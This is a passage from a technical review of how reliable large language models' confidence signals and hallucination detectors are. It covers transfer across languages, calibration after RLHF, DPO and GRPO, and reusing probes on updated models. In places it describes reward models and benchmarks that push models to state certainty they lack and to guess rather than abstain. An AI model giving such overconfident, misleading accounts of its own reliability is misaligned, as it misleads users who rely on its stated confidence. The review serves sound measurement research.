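| Russian | 0.80 (+0.01) | 0.72 (−0.08) | 0.78 (−0.05) | 0.73 (−0.06) |
| Japanese | 0.64 (−0.23) | 0.72 (−0.07) | 0.77 (−0.03) | 0.72 (−0.01) |

All 20 transfers beat chance. The average loss is about 0.05, much less than most detectors lost when the task changed.

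Kyriakou and colleagues repeated the experiment with each of the six languages as the source. Transfer was generally best between languages of the same branch and script. Japanese was consistently the hardest target, though that did not necessarily make it the worst source. Averaged over both models and both question sets, the results from French and English were:

| Test language | AUROC lost, French source | AUROC lost, English source | ECE added, French source | ECE added, English source |
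|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | – | 0.03 | – | 0.05 |
| Spanish | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| English | 0.04 | – | 0.05 | – |
| Polish | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Russian | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Japanese | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The detector loses more AUROC in languages more distant from French, likely because the direction separating right from wrong answers differs more between languages that have less in common. But the evidence from French alone is thin. Japanese has the largest loss only because of Qwen's result on MKQA. In the other three tests, the average loss in Japanese was 0.04, about the same as in Polish.

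English doesn't fit the pattern well. For Qwen on MKQA, the French-trained probe did worse in English than in Russian, even though English shares an alphabet and much of its vocabulary with French and is the models' strongest language. In Russian, it slightly beat the probe trained in Russian. On the same test, the version that uses activations from the end of the question lost no performance in English, so the loss seems to involve what the activations add after the model has written its answer. The loss was much smaller for Llama, so it may be specific to Qwen.

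### Errors by the automatic judge

GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it judged which answers were right. Two native speakers per language checked 50 of these verdicts, and the models agreed with them 90% of the time. The models did worst in Japanese, where they accepted only 62% of the answers that both speakers considered right. The figures imply that they rejected 5 of just 13 such answers, so the true rate is very uncertain.

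If the estimate of the judge's error rate is roughly correct, these errors distort the accuracy figures. Qwen's measured accuracy on MKQA is 12% in Japanese and 18% in French. Correcting for the errors raises these figures to about 17% and 19%, which removes most of the difference. The correction would also lower the measured overconfidence in Japanese by up to five percentage points.

The effect on ranking should be smaller. If the judge's wrongful rejections were unrelated to the probe's scores, about 7% of the answers labelled wrong would be right, and a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear as 0.78. The Japanese-trained probe also scored 0.87 on the same noisy labels, so random errors can't explain a gap of 0.23. Systematic errors could explain part of it, because a probe trained in Japanese can learn to predict the judge's errors as well as the model's.

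### Why calibration fails differently

This table gives the model's accuracy, followed by the ECE of the same French-trained probe:

| Test language | Qwen, MKQA | Qwen, Global-MMLU | Llama, MKQA | Llama, Global-MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 18%, 0.12 | 27%, 0.16 | 27%, 0.11 | 24%, 0.15 |
| Spanish | 18%, 0.20 | 26%, 0.21 | 24%, 0.54 | 24%, 0.12 |
| English | 26%, 0.22 | 40%, 0.24 | 38%, 0.16 | 35%, 0.17 |
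| Polish | 16%, 0.24 | 23%, 0.27 | 26%, 0.15 | 19%, 0.36 |
| Russian | 13%, 0.16 | 22%, 0.42 | 17%, 0.11 | 19%, 0.35 |
| Japanese | 12%, 0.16 | 22%, 0.31 | 14%, 0.49 | 17%, 0.29 |

A change in accuracy alone can upset calibration, so calibration should carry over best between languages in which the model is about equally accurate. Kyriakou and colleagues report that it did.

Their figures only partly support this explanation. Accuracy is lower in every target language than in English, and across the 20 transfers from English, the drop in accuracy correlates at about 0.5 with the added ECE. Across the 20 transfers from French, the size of the accuracy difference barely correlates with the added ECE. The direction of the difference matters more. Calibration worsened least in English, where accuracy is higher than in French, and most in Japanese, where it is lower. But Japanese is also the most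 distant language, so these results can't fully separate the effect of accuracy from that of distance.

The weighting used in training helps explain why low accuracy is harmful. Right answers were rare, so the team gave them extra weight to balance the two classes. With full balancing, an ideal probe would score an answer with an 18% chance of being right at 50%. The probe was therefore probably overconfident even in French, and the gap between its scores and the model's accuracy widens in languages where the model is less accurate.

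The worst result in the table is for Llama on MKQA in Spanish, where the ECE is 0.54, compared with 0.11 in French. Accuracy can't explain the difference, because Llama is right 24% of the time in Spanish and 27% in French. If right and wrong answers had kept their usual scores, that three-point fall would have changed the average gap between confidence and accuracy by at most three points. Something must have raised the scores of Spanish answers in general.

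One possible explanation is a constant difference between the languages. If all Spanish activations lie slightly further along $\mathbf{v}$ than French ones, every Spanish answer's score is higher by the same amount before $\sigma$ turns it into a probability. Adding 2 to the scores would raise a probability of 27% to 73% without changing the order of any two answers. This fits the AUROC on that test, which was still 0.77. The team standardised activations in every language with the French averages, so the method would not remove such a difference. Subtracting each language's own average would need no labels, but they didn't try it.

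Whatever the cause, the probe clearly failed silently. If all of its error was overconfidence, it gave an average score of about 78% to answers that were right only 24% of the time.

The version that reads the end of the question was usually better calibrated in new languages. For Qwen on MKQA, its ECE in the five target languages ranged from 0.11 to 0.18, compared with 0.16 to 0.24 for the version that reads the answer. However, its ranking was weaker, with an AUROC of only 0.57 in Japanese.

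### Comparison with token probability

Token probability, with the usual adjustment for length, had an average AUROC of 0.77 over the 20 transfers from French, slightly higher than the probe's 0.75. It ranked answers better than the probe in 12 of the 20. Probes trained in the target languages did best, with an average of 0.79.

The probe was clearly better calibrated than the token probabilities, with an average ECE of 0.26 compared with 0.48. But this comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled French answers, while the token probabilities were raw. Rescaling them on the same answers would have made the comparison fairer.

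A detector that gave every answer a score of zero would look about as well calibrated as P(True) did for Qwen. That detector's ECE and Brier score would both equal the share of right answers in each language, and P(True)'s were almost equal to it. P(True)'s AUROC was also below 0.5 in several languages.

### Why the middle layers matter

Earlier research on multilingual models found that layers near the input and output handle language-specific features, while the middle layers represent meaning in a form that languages largely share. Researchers still disagree about whether this shared form is neutral or closer to English. Either way, a probe trained in one language is more likely to work in another if it reads the middle layers.

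The learned weights are consistent with this. At the end of the answer, the probe gave less weight to early layers and more to middle ones, and the pattern was similar for all six source languages. Kyriakou and colleagues then removed three neighbouring layers at a time. Removing middle layers made the probe worse, while removing later layers sometimes improved transfer, probably because the later layers contain details specific to French. The same layers proved important when they swapped activations between answers, which removes a layer's information without changing its typical values.

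A probe that weighted all layers equally did about as well as one that learned the weights. Neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, so a simple average still includes the signal from the middle layers. Removing layers from the equal-weight probe hurt performance most at the same layers as before.

*Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) studied how models represent questions they can and can't answer, and described a linear signal in middle to upper-middle layers that transfers between languages. The newer experiment extends this finding to whether a particular written answer is right.

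### Calibration of the model's own probabilities

Researchers noticed that multilingual models could be poorly calibrated before chatbots were common. In 2022, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues found that two such models, mBERT and XLM-R, were poorly calibrated in languages with little training data, such as Swahili. In 2023, Yahan Yang and colleagues found that question-answering models were generally less well calibrated outside English, and that adding examples in other languages partly corrected this.

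*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight families of newer models in more than 100 languages, measuring confidence as the probability a model gave to its chosen answer on multiple-choice questions. LLaMA3 had an expected calibration error of 0.05 in English and an average of 0.23 in 14 other languages. The gap was far smaller for Qwen3, whose training data cover 119 languages, with 0.12 in English and 0.14 in the others. LLaMA3 tended to be underconfident outside English, whereas Aya, a model designed for multilingual use, was overconfident in every language, so no single correction would suit both.

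They also calculated confidence at earlier layers by applying the model's output step to each layer and taking the probability of the model's final answer. English was best calibrated at the last layer, but most other languages did better somewhat earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in LLaMA3. These layers are later than the ones the French-trained probe relied on, perhaps because the output step only works on activations that are already close to becoming words.

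Choosing the best layers separately for each language reduced LLaMA3's average ECE from 0.22 to 0.06, and a further correction reduced it to 0.03. However, the method needs labelled answers in every language, which a transferable probe is supposed to avoid.

A recent test suggests the gap persists in newer models. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 models fine-tuned to give a probability for each option in a decision, such as whether a request is harmful. Across 13 languages, accuracy was 3.5 percentage points lower than in English on the same items, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. A confidence cut-off that gave 95% accuracy on accepted answers in English gave 90% in Tamil. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil (AUROC 0.853, compared with 0.895 in English), so raising the cut-off could restore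 95% accuracy only by rejecting many more answers.

Du and colleagues compared human translations of the same items with translations by a language model, and models scored higher on the language model's translations in all 23 comparisons. On one reading test, the scores were 94.1% with human translation and 97.7% with language-model translation, compared with 98.8% in English. A benchmark that a language model has translated from English may therefore make a detector's multilingual performance look better than it is.

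### Calibration across languages in mathematics

A confidence probe can be trained without correctness labels. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) had each model answer each question twice and recorded only whether the two answers matched. A single match is weak evidence about one question, but over many questions a probe can learn which activations go with answers the model tends to repeat. A second step then adjusts the scores to match the observed rate of agreement.

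They tested nine reasoning models on easy maths problems in English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Arabic and Indonesian. They split the languages into two groups in four ways, one of which separated Romance languages from the rest. For each split, they trained on each group and tested on the other.

| Signal | Average ECE on the other languages | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
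| Probe trained on agreement | 0.076 | 0.139 |
| Token probability, adjusted using agreement | 0.081 | 0.153 |
| Raw token probability | 0.135 | 0.169 |
| Stated confidence | 0.175 | 0.195 |

Calibration transferred better here than in the French experiment, but here the models were right far more often, the second step corrected overconfidence in the training languages, and most training groups contained several languages. Changing the language harmed calibration less than changing the source of the maths problems, which raised the probe's ECE to 0.095. The method's target is agreement rather than correctness, so it can't correct for errors that a model makes consistently.

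### Languages with little training data

The six languages in the main experiment don't include any with very little training data, for which Kyriakou and colleagues expect transfer to be worse. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) support this expectation in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, where they trained small neural networks on the activations of four models and tested them in German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu.

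On questions about capital cities, detectors trained in the target language still had an average AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74, even though the models' accuracy in Bengali and Urdu was about two thirds lower than in English. Detectors trained only in English did much worse. Their average drops imply AUROCs of a little over 0.6 in German and between about 0.5 and 0.6 in the other three languages. Training one detector on all five languages raised the scores to between 0.67 and 0.72.

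The drop in German is surprising, since German is closer to English than most languages in the French experiment are to French. It probably occurs because Datta and colleagues read the last layer at the first word of the answer, where the activations mostly determine which word comes next in that language. Their results therefore don't rule out better transfer from middle layers to Bengali or Urdu, and nobody has yet run the layer-weighted probe on these languages.

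Low accuracy can also make calibration look better than it is. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, LLaMA3's lowest ECE outside English was 0.08, in Yoruba. But its accuracy there was 27% on four-option questions, close to guessing, and its AUROC was only 0.58. On a reading test in 122 languages, LLaMA3's AUROC tended to be higher in languages with a larger share of web pages (rank correlation 0.66).

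Two other results support this. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports that a detector based on activations did almost as well in French as in English but did worst in Amharic. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on data in widely used languages raised model confidence in low-resource languages too, with little or no gain in accuracy.

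The choice of model can affect accuracy as much as the language does. Du and colleagues found that all eight models with a Qwen3.8 base lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the other 17 models lost between 2.9 and 5.7.

### Which questions go to a larger model

Some systems save money by answering each question with a small model and sending only the uncertain ones to a larger model. If confidence differs between languages, access to the larger model will differ too. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) measured this in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, using three pairs of small open models and three multiple-choice datasets. It defined confidence as the difference in probability between the two most likely options.

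Questions from all four languages were pooled, and the half with the lowest confidence went to the larger model. For Qwen3 on a reading test, the share sent to the larger model differed by 30 percentage points between the highest and lowest languages. On average, 44% of English questions went to the larger model, compared with 51% to 53% in the other languages.

When the researchers escalated the same share of questions in every language, accuracy rose by 1.35 points in English and fell by 0.26 to 0.56 points in the others. So the pooled ranking's smaller share for English can't be justified by English speakers having less to gain from the larger model. The gains and losses almost cancel out, which means the uneven allocation did not improve average accuracy. In seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, overall accuracy with equal shares was statistically indistinguishable from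 accuracy with the pooled ranking.

Equal shares can't help when confidence is uninformative within each language. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, low confidence barely predicted which errors the larger model would correct, with an AUROC of 0.51. The small models were wrong 63% to 86% of the time even on the fifth of questions where they were most confident.

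## Confidence before and after instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

A confidence score can also become unreliable because the model has changed. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer.

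### Early evidence

Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that large base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Their RLHF models looked poorly calibrated, but dividing the models' raw scores by a single constant fixed most of the problem. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 also reported that the base model was well calibrated and that post-training made it less so.

Tian and colleagues found that RLHF models' stated confidence was generally better calibrated than their token probabilities, so asking a model how sure it is might be enough.

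Either the training or the chat template could have caused this loss, because researchers had tested tuned models only with the template. A chat template is the layout in which a chat model normally receives its input, and it marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant.

### Six models before and after post-training

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested the two separately. They took six open models whose developers had released both the base and the tuned version, gave them questions from MMLU, and read off the probabilities of the letters A to D. They ran each tuned model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once in the chat template. These are the expected calibration errors:

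| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template | Accuracy, base to chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 63% to 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 74% to 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 68% to 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 81% to 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 49% to 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 73% to 74% |

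On average, expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 15.8 percentage points, while accuracy rose by almost five. The training accounts for 13.1 of the 15.8 points and the chat template for 2.7. In each model family, ECE rose about twice as much or more in the smaller model as in the larger one. Developers usually combine supervised training with reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show which of the two caused the increase in ECE.

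The paper describes ECE as covering all four options of each question, but the figures look more like the error on the chosen option alone. Suppose a model puts all its probability on one option every time and is right 58% of the time, as Gemma 3 4B was. The chosen options have a gap of 0.42 between confidence and accuracy, and they make up a quarter of all options. The other three have a confidence of zero but are right 14% of the time. Over all four options, that gives

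$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{1}{4}(0.42) + \tfrac{3}{4}(0.14) = 0.21$$

Gemma's reported ECE is twice that, and almost exactly its error rate of 41.9%. If the figure describes chosen answers, Gemma was close to 100% confident in nearly all of them.

### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the models directly how confident they were, using P(True), a percentage, and a phrase from "very low" to "very high". They presented all four options of each question in turn and asked about each one separately. In the chat template, they could place the option in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. These are the average ECEs for the six models:

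| Signal | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, answer in assistant's turn | Tuned, answer in user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Post-training made all three signals worse on average, although stated confidence was already poor in the base models. The chat template had a less consistent effect, improving the calibration of P(True) in three of the six models.

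These results are compatible with Tian and colleagues' finding that stated confidence can beat token probability, because the task is different. Here the models rated three wrong answers for every right one, including many they would never have chosen. Exactly one option is correct, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. The totals were between 198% and 315%, depending on the signal, when the answers were in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's turn.

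Moving an answer from the user's turn to the assistant's raised confidence by 16 points when measured by P(True), 18 by percentages and 27 by phrases. The researchers had inserted the answers, so the model can't have been recognising its own work. They attribute the increase to the model treating an answer in its own turn as one it must have had good reason to give. Sycophancy would instead have made models more confident in the user's answers.

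The prompts for stated confidence also differed slightly. One asked whether "your answer" was correct and the other whether "the answer" was, which could explain some of the effect. But the effect also appeared on open-ended questions, maths problems and TruthfulQA. In OpenAI's GPT-5.2, tested on MMLU, the effect was 8 points for P(True), 11 for percentages and 22 for phrases.

This suggests fixing the problem by putting the model's answer in the user's turn before asking how likely it is to be right. The fix needs one extra query but no training or labels. For percentages, it closed most of the gap between the tuned models and their base versions, and for phrases, it made the tuned models better than the base models. For P(True), it closed only about half the gap.

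Putting the answer in the user's turn works at least partly by lowering confidence for all answers, which helps any overconfident model. Assigning 25% to every option would give a Brier score of 0.1875 on this test. Phrases averaged 0.181, only slightly better, while P(True) averaged 0.208 and percentages 0.352, both worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the change also helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

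### How rewards can produce overconfidence

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms by which RLHF may make models overconfident, and all of them may operate in the same model. One starts with the reward model. Jixuan Leng and colleagues reported in 2025 that reward models often give higher scores to answers that sound confident, whether or not they are correct. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If "It was definitely 1912" scores higher than "It was probably 1912", the language model learns to write "definitely" even when the year is wrong.

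A second mechanism affects the probabilities themselves. Jiancong Xiao and colleagues called it preference collapse in 2025. As a model learns to produce preferred answers, it moves probability away from the alternatives, including some that may be right. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, shows how strong the pressure can be. Its loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is

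$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{r(y_w)}{r(y_l)}\right), \qquad r(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, and $\beta$ controls how far the two may drift apart. The loss depends on how much the odds between the two answers have changed, and places no value on either probability being accurate. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the term $\sigma(\cdot)$ reaches 90% only after the odds in favour of the preferred answer have grown by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. A long answer can spread such a change over hundreds of tokens. For an answer of one or two tokens, it would mean near-certainty.

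The third mechanism needs no human preferences. Suppose a model faces many similar questions that it can't tell apart, and answer A is right for 70% of them and answer B for the rest. If the model gives A with probability $q$ and earns one point for each right answer, its expected reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

This is highest at $q = 1$. The model earns most by always answering A, and its token probability then indicates 100% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time. Pretraining and supervised tuning use a different objective, cross-entropy, which here equals

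$$-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$$

and is lowest at $q = 0.7$. In this example, predicting the data leads to calibrated probabilities and maximising the number of right answers does not.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the best policy under such a reward puts all its probability on a single correct solution. But any mixture of correct solutions would earn the same full reward, so the reward allows this collapse without requiring it.

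Common benchmarks create a similar incentive. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Guessing can then only help a model's score, so developers who train for those scores will reward guessing.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Developers now often use reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as maths with known answers or code with tests. The most common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of solutions to one problem, and each gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each reward with the group's average $m$ and standard deviation $s$:

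$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Training makes solutions with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If six out of eight solutions are right, each right one gets an $A_i$ of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73, regardless of the model's confidence in it.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way on maths problems. During training, the average confidence derived from its token probabilities rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the standard deviation of those scores fell from about 0.08 to 0.03. These are the averages over five maths tests, before and after GRPO:

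| Signal | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 49.0% to 60.4% | 0.311 to 0.248 | 0.312 to 0.362 | 0.796 to 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | 46.4% to 57.4% | 0.435 to 0.372 | 0.426 to 0.363 | 0.609 to 0.532 |

Accuracy differs between the rows because the models did slightly worse when they also had to state their confidence.

Ma and colleagues conclude that GRPO damages calibration, but ECE improved for both signals. The model became more confident, but its accuracy rose by more, which narrowed the gap between the two. They base their conclusion on a separate measure of overconfidence that counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Under their formula, this measure can't exceed ECE, yet it often does. They probably averaged over the answers in those bins instead of over all answers. If so, the overconfident answers became more overconfident,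 but the measure doesn't show how many there were. For stated confidence, even this measure improved.

The loss of discrimination is clearer, at least in maths. After GRPO, token probability still ranked answers fairly well, but stated confidence ranked them barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning doesn't always make confidence worse at picking out errors, though. In a separate run on code, the AUROC of token probability rose on all three tests, in one case from 0.659 to 0.788.

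### Supervised tuning, GRPO and DPO on the same data

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared three training methods on the same data. They trained a version of Qwen3-4B that had already been through reinforcement learning on seven tasks, including news classification, trivia and school maths. For classification, they measured the probability the model gave its chosen label. For open answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and measured the probability it gave to "Yes".

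| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but the results show this only for how well confidence ranked answers after DPO. The ranking score fell most on school maths, from 0.773 to 0.629. Both methods lowered expected calibration error (ECE). When a model is overconfident throughout and its confidence stays the same, each point of extra accuracy removes a point of ECE. GRPO raised accuracy by 2.4 points and lowered ECE by 2.8, so the higher accuracy could account for most of the improvement. Xie and colleagues give the same explanation.

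Supervised tuning did much better on both measures, but it had the advantage of training data that covered all seven test tasks and included examples of the model judging its own answers. The model was learning to predict its own errors on familiar kinds of question, and the experiment doesn't show whether that skill carries over to new ones.

The choice of training examples also affected accuracy. Tuning the model on the original solutions in the maths dataset lowered its accuracy on that dataset from 92.5% to 83.1%, while tuning it on correct solutions it had written itself raised accuracy to 94.6%. This second approach, called self-distillation, changes the model's style of reasoning less.

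Better calibration also made the score easier to use. The team built a trivia system that looked up documents only when confidence was below a cut-off. With the starting model, raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up from 25% to only 31%, because most scores were close to 0 or 1. With the supervised model, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. At a cut-off of 0.7, the system looked up 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from looking up all of them.

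Some of the apparent damage to ranking comes from how researchers calculate confidence from the model's probabilities. A chat model may put much of its probability on openings such as "Sure", leaving little for the answer itself. Xie and colleagues correct for this by dividing the probability of the chosen label by the total for all valid labels. If "Yes" has probability 0.3 and "No" has 0.1, the confidence in "Yes" becomes 0.75. This raised AUROC from 0.457 to 0.788 for Gemma 3 4B on yes/no questions, so the model's probabilities did contain a useful signal.

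Supervised tuning can cause overconfidence if it goes on too long. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) tuned Llama3-8B on science questions. ECE reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy barely improved. Cross-entropy training gives calibrated probabilities when the model can only learn how often each answer is right. But a large model can memorise its training examples, and it then lowers its loss by moving its confidence in each answer towards 100%. To prevent this, the team saves a copy of the model from the point where calibration was best and penalises later versions for moving away from its predictions. Choosing that point requires labelled questions outside the training set.

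### When rescaling is enough

Temperature scaling, which worked for Kadavath and colleagues, is the simplest correction for overconfidence. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant $T$ before turning them into probabilities. With two options and $T = 2$, a confidence of 99% becomes 91% and one of 95% becomes 81%. Answers keep the same ranking by confidence, so AUROC doesn't change. Fitting $T$ requires some labelled answers but doesn't change the model, so its accuracy stays the same.

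Rescaling is enough only if the scores still usually rank right answers above wrong ones. After GRPO in maths, token probability had an AUROC of 0.749, so rescaling it well would give a usable signal. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.532, so it would be almost useless for finding errors even if it were well calibrated. Rescaling also can't separate right answers from wrong ones when the model gives both the same confidence, such as 100%.

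Ma and colleagues tried a more flexible correction, a small neural network that predicts correctness from statistics about the token probabilities. Its average ECE was 0.271 and its average AUROC was 0.575, both worse than for the token probabilities after GRPO. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning distorts the model's internal representations. But the network's inputs didn't include activations, and it ranked answers much less well than a simple score based on token probabilities. Poor fitting would explain the result just as well. Post-training may still change internal representations, as the weaker detection of sycophantic lies in chat models suggests.

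### Training for accuracy and calibration together

Another approach is to include calibration in the reinforcement learning itself. Ma and colleagues compared three such methods with ordinary GRPO on Qwen3-8B. RLCR has the model state its confidence and subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for a right answer. CCGSPG adjusts GRPO's updates according to the model's token probabilities. DCPO, the team's own method, rewards the solution and the confidence that follows it separately. Accuracy and ECE are averages over the five maths tests, and AUROC is for MATH-500.

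| Training | Signal | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Token probability | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.726 |
| GRPO | Stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.475 |
| CCGSPG | Token probability | 57.6% | 0.230 | 0.853 |
| RLCR | Stated confidence | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.782 |
| DCPO | Stated confidence | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.861 |

RLCR and CCGSPG improved calibration but lost some accuracy. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between calibration and accuracy. Solutions that the model is confident in are also more likely to be right, so training that lowers confidence by making those solutions less likely also makes right answers less likely. RLCR was 3.9 points less accurate than GRPO without stated confidence, but only 0.9 points less accurate than GRPO with it. The loss was larger on AIME 2024, where accuracy fell from 40.0% to 32.8%.

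DCPO avoids most of the conflict by applying the correctness reward only to the solution's tokens and the calibration reward only to the stated confidence's tokens. The target for the stated confidence is a weighted average of whether the solution is right (1 or 0) and the share of right solutions in its group. If six of eight solutions are right and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 0.875 for a right solution and 0.375 for a wrong one. Training the solution and the stated confidence together instead lowered average accuracy from 60.8% to 57.3% and raised ECE from 0.128 to 0.258.

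The share of right solutions matters because the confidence reward depends on the absolute distance from the target. Suppose the target were only 1 or 0, and the model knew that its solutions to a problem were right 75% of the time. Its expected distance from the target at a stated confidence of $c$ would be

$$0.75(1-c) + 0.25c = 0.75 - 0.5c$$

This is smallest at $c = 1$, so the model would do best by claiming certainty. A squared penalty such as the Brier score doesn't have this problem. If the group's share is the only target, the best answer is 75%, but the model can't learn to distinguish right from wrong solutions to the same problem. The mixture is a compromise, and it had a lower ECE in the ablation tests than either part alone.

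DCPO has been tried on only one model, which was trained and tested either on maths problems or on code problems. The method also needs answers that a program can check. These experiments don't show that a model trained this way would state sensible confidence levels about law or history.

For models already in use, Beier Luo and colleagues proposed in 2025 correcting a tuned model's confidence by using its better-calibrated base model as a guide. The method needs no labelled answers, but it requires access to the base model, which many companies don't release.

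### Calibration of meaning

Token probabilities could become unreliable even if the spread of meanings across repeated answers stayed informative. To test whether a model's confidence in a meaning is calibrated, researchers group sampled answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and use the share in the largest group as the confidence. If 14 of 20 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

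Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues reported in 2025 that base models are well calibrated in this sense, although pretraining only teaches them to predict tokens. They also found that reinforcement learning damages this calibration. One would expect this from the mechanisms above, since a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will also repeat that answer when it is wrong.

### What developers disclose

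Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in developers' recent reports, and single out the GPT-4 report as an earlier exception. Recent reports do contain related evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on four tests of factual recall, and gives a net score of right answers minus wrong ones. A model with a probability $p$ of being right gains $2p - 1$ on average by answering, so it should answer whenever $p$ is above 50%. The net score therefore rewards a model for answering when it is more likely to be right than wrong and abstaining otherwise, but doesn't measure whether answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. It can also hide large differences in behaviour, since a model with 60 right and 20 wrong answers out of 100 gets the same score as one with 50 right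 and 10 wrong.

Counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately is more informative than the net score. Mythos 5 had a higher net score than Claude Opus 4.8 on all four tests because it got more questions right, but Opus 4.8 gave fewer wrong answers on three of them. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports a further shift in the same direction. The newer model abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, so its net score was about the same.

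OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures hallucinations on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. It reports how often Astra makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The hallucination section gives no measure of confidence, so readers can't tell whether the remaining errors are easier to spot.

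## Reusing a detector on a later version of the model or on another model

Post-training can worsen the calibration of a model's own probabilities. It also changes the activations that probes read, so a developer may have to collect new labelled answers and retrain the probe after every update. How well the old probe works on the new model depends mostly on whether the new model was trained from the old one's weights.

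### From a base model to its tuned version

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, trained probes on base models and used them unchanged on the tuned versions. They average a middle layer's activations over true statements $T$ and over false statements $F$, and the difference between the two averages is the probe's direction:

$$\mathbf{t} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{s \in T}\mathbf{h}(s) - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{s \in F}\mathbf{h}(s)$$

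The team had six sets of statements. They trained on five and tested on the sixth, so no probe had seen the test subject before. This table gives accuracy on the tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B:

| Test statements | Llama, tuned model's own probe | Llama, base model's probe | Mistral, tuned model's own probe | Mistral, base model's probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 94.7% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.8% |
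| Meanings of Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 84.1% | 88.8% |
| Inventors' home countries | 88.7% | 92.2% | 87.9% | 90.2% |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Symbols of elements | 96.2% | 95.1% | 79.9% | 84.2% |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |

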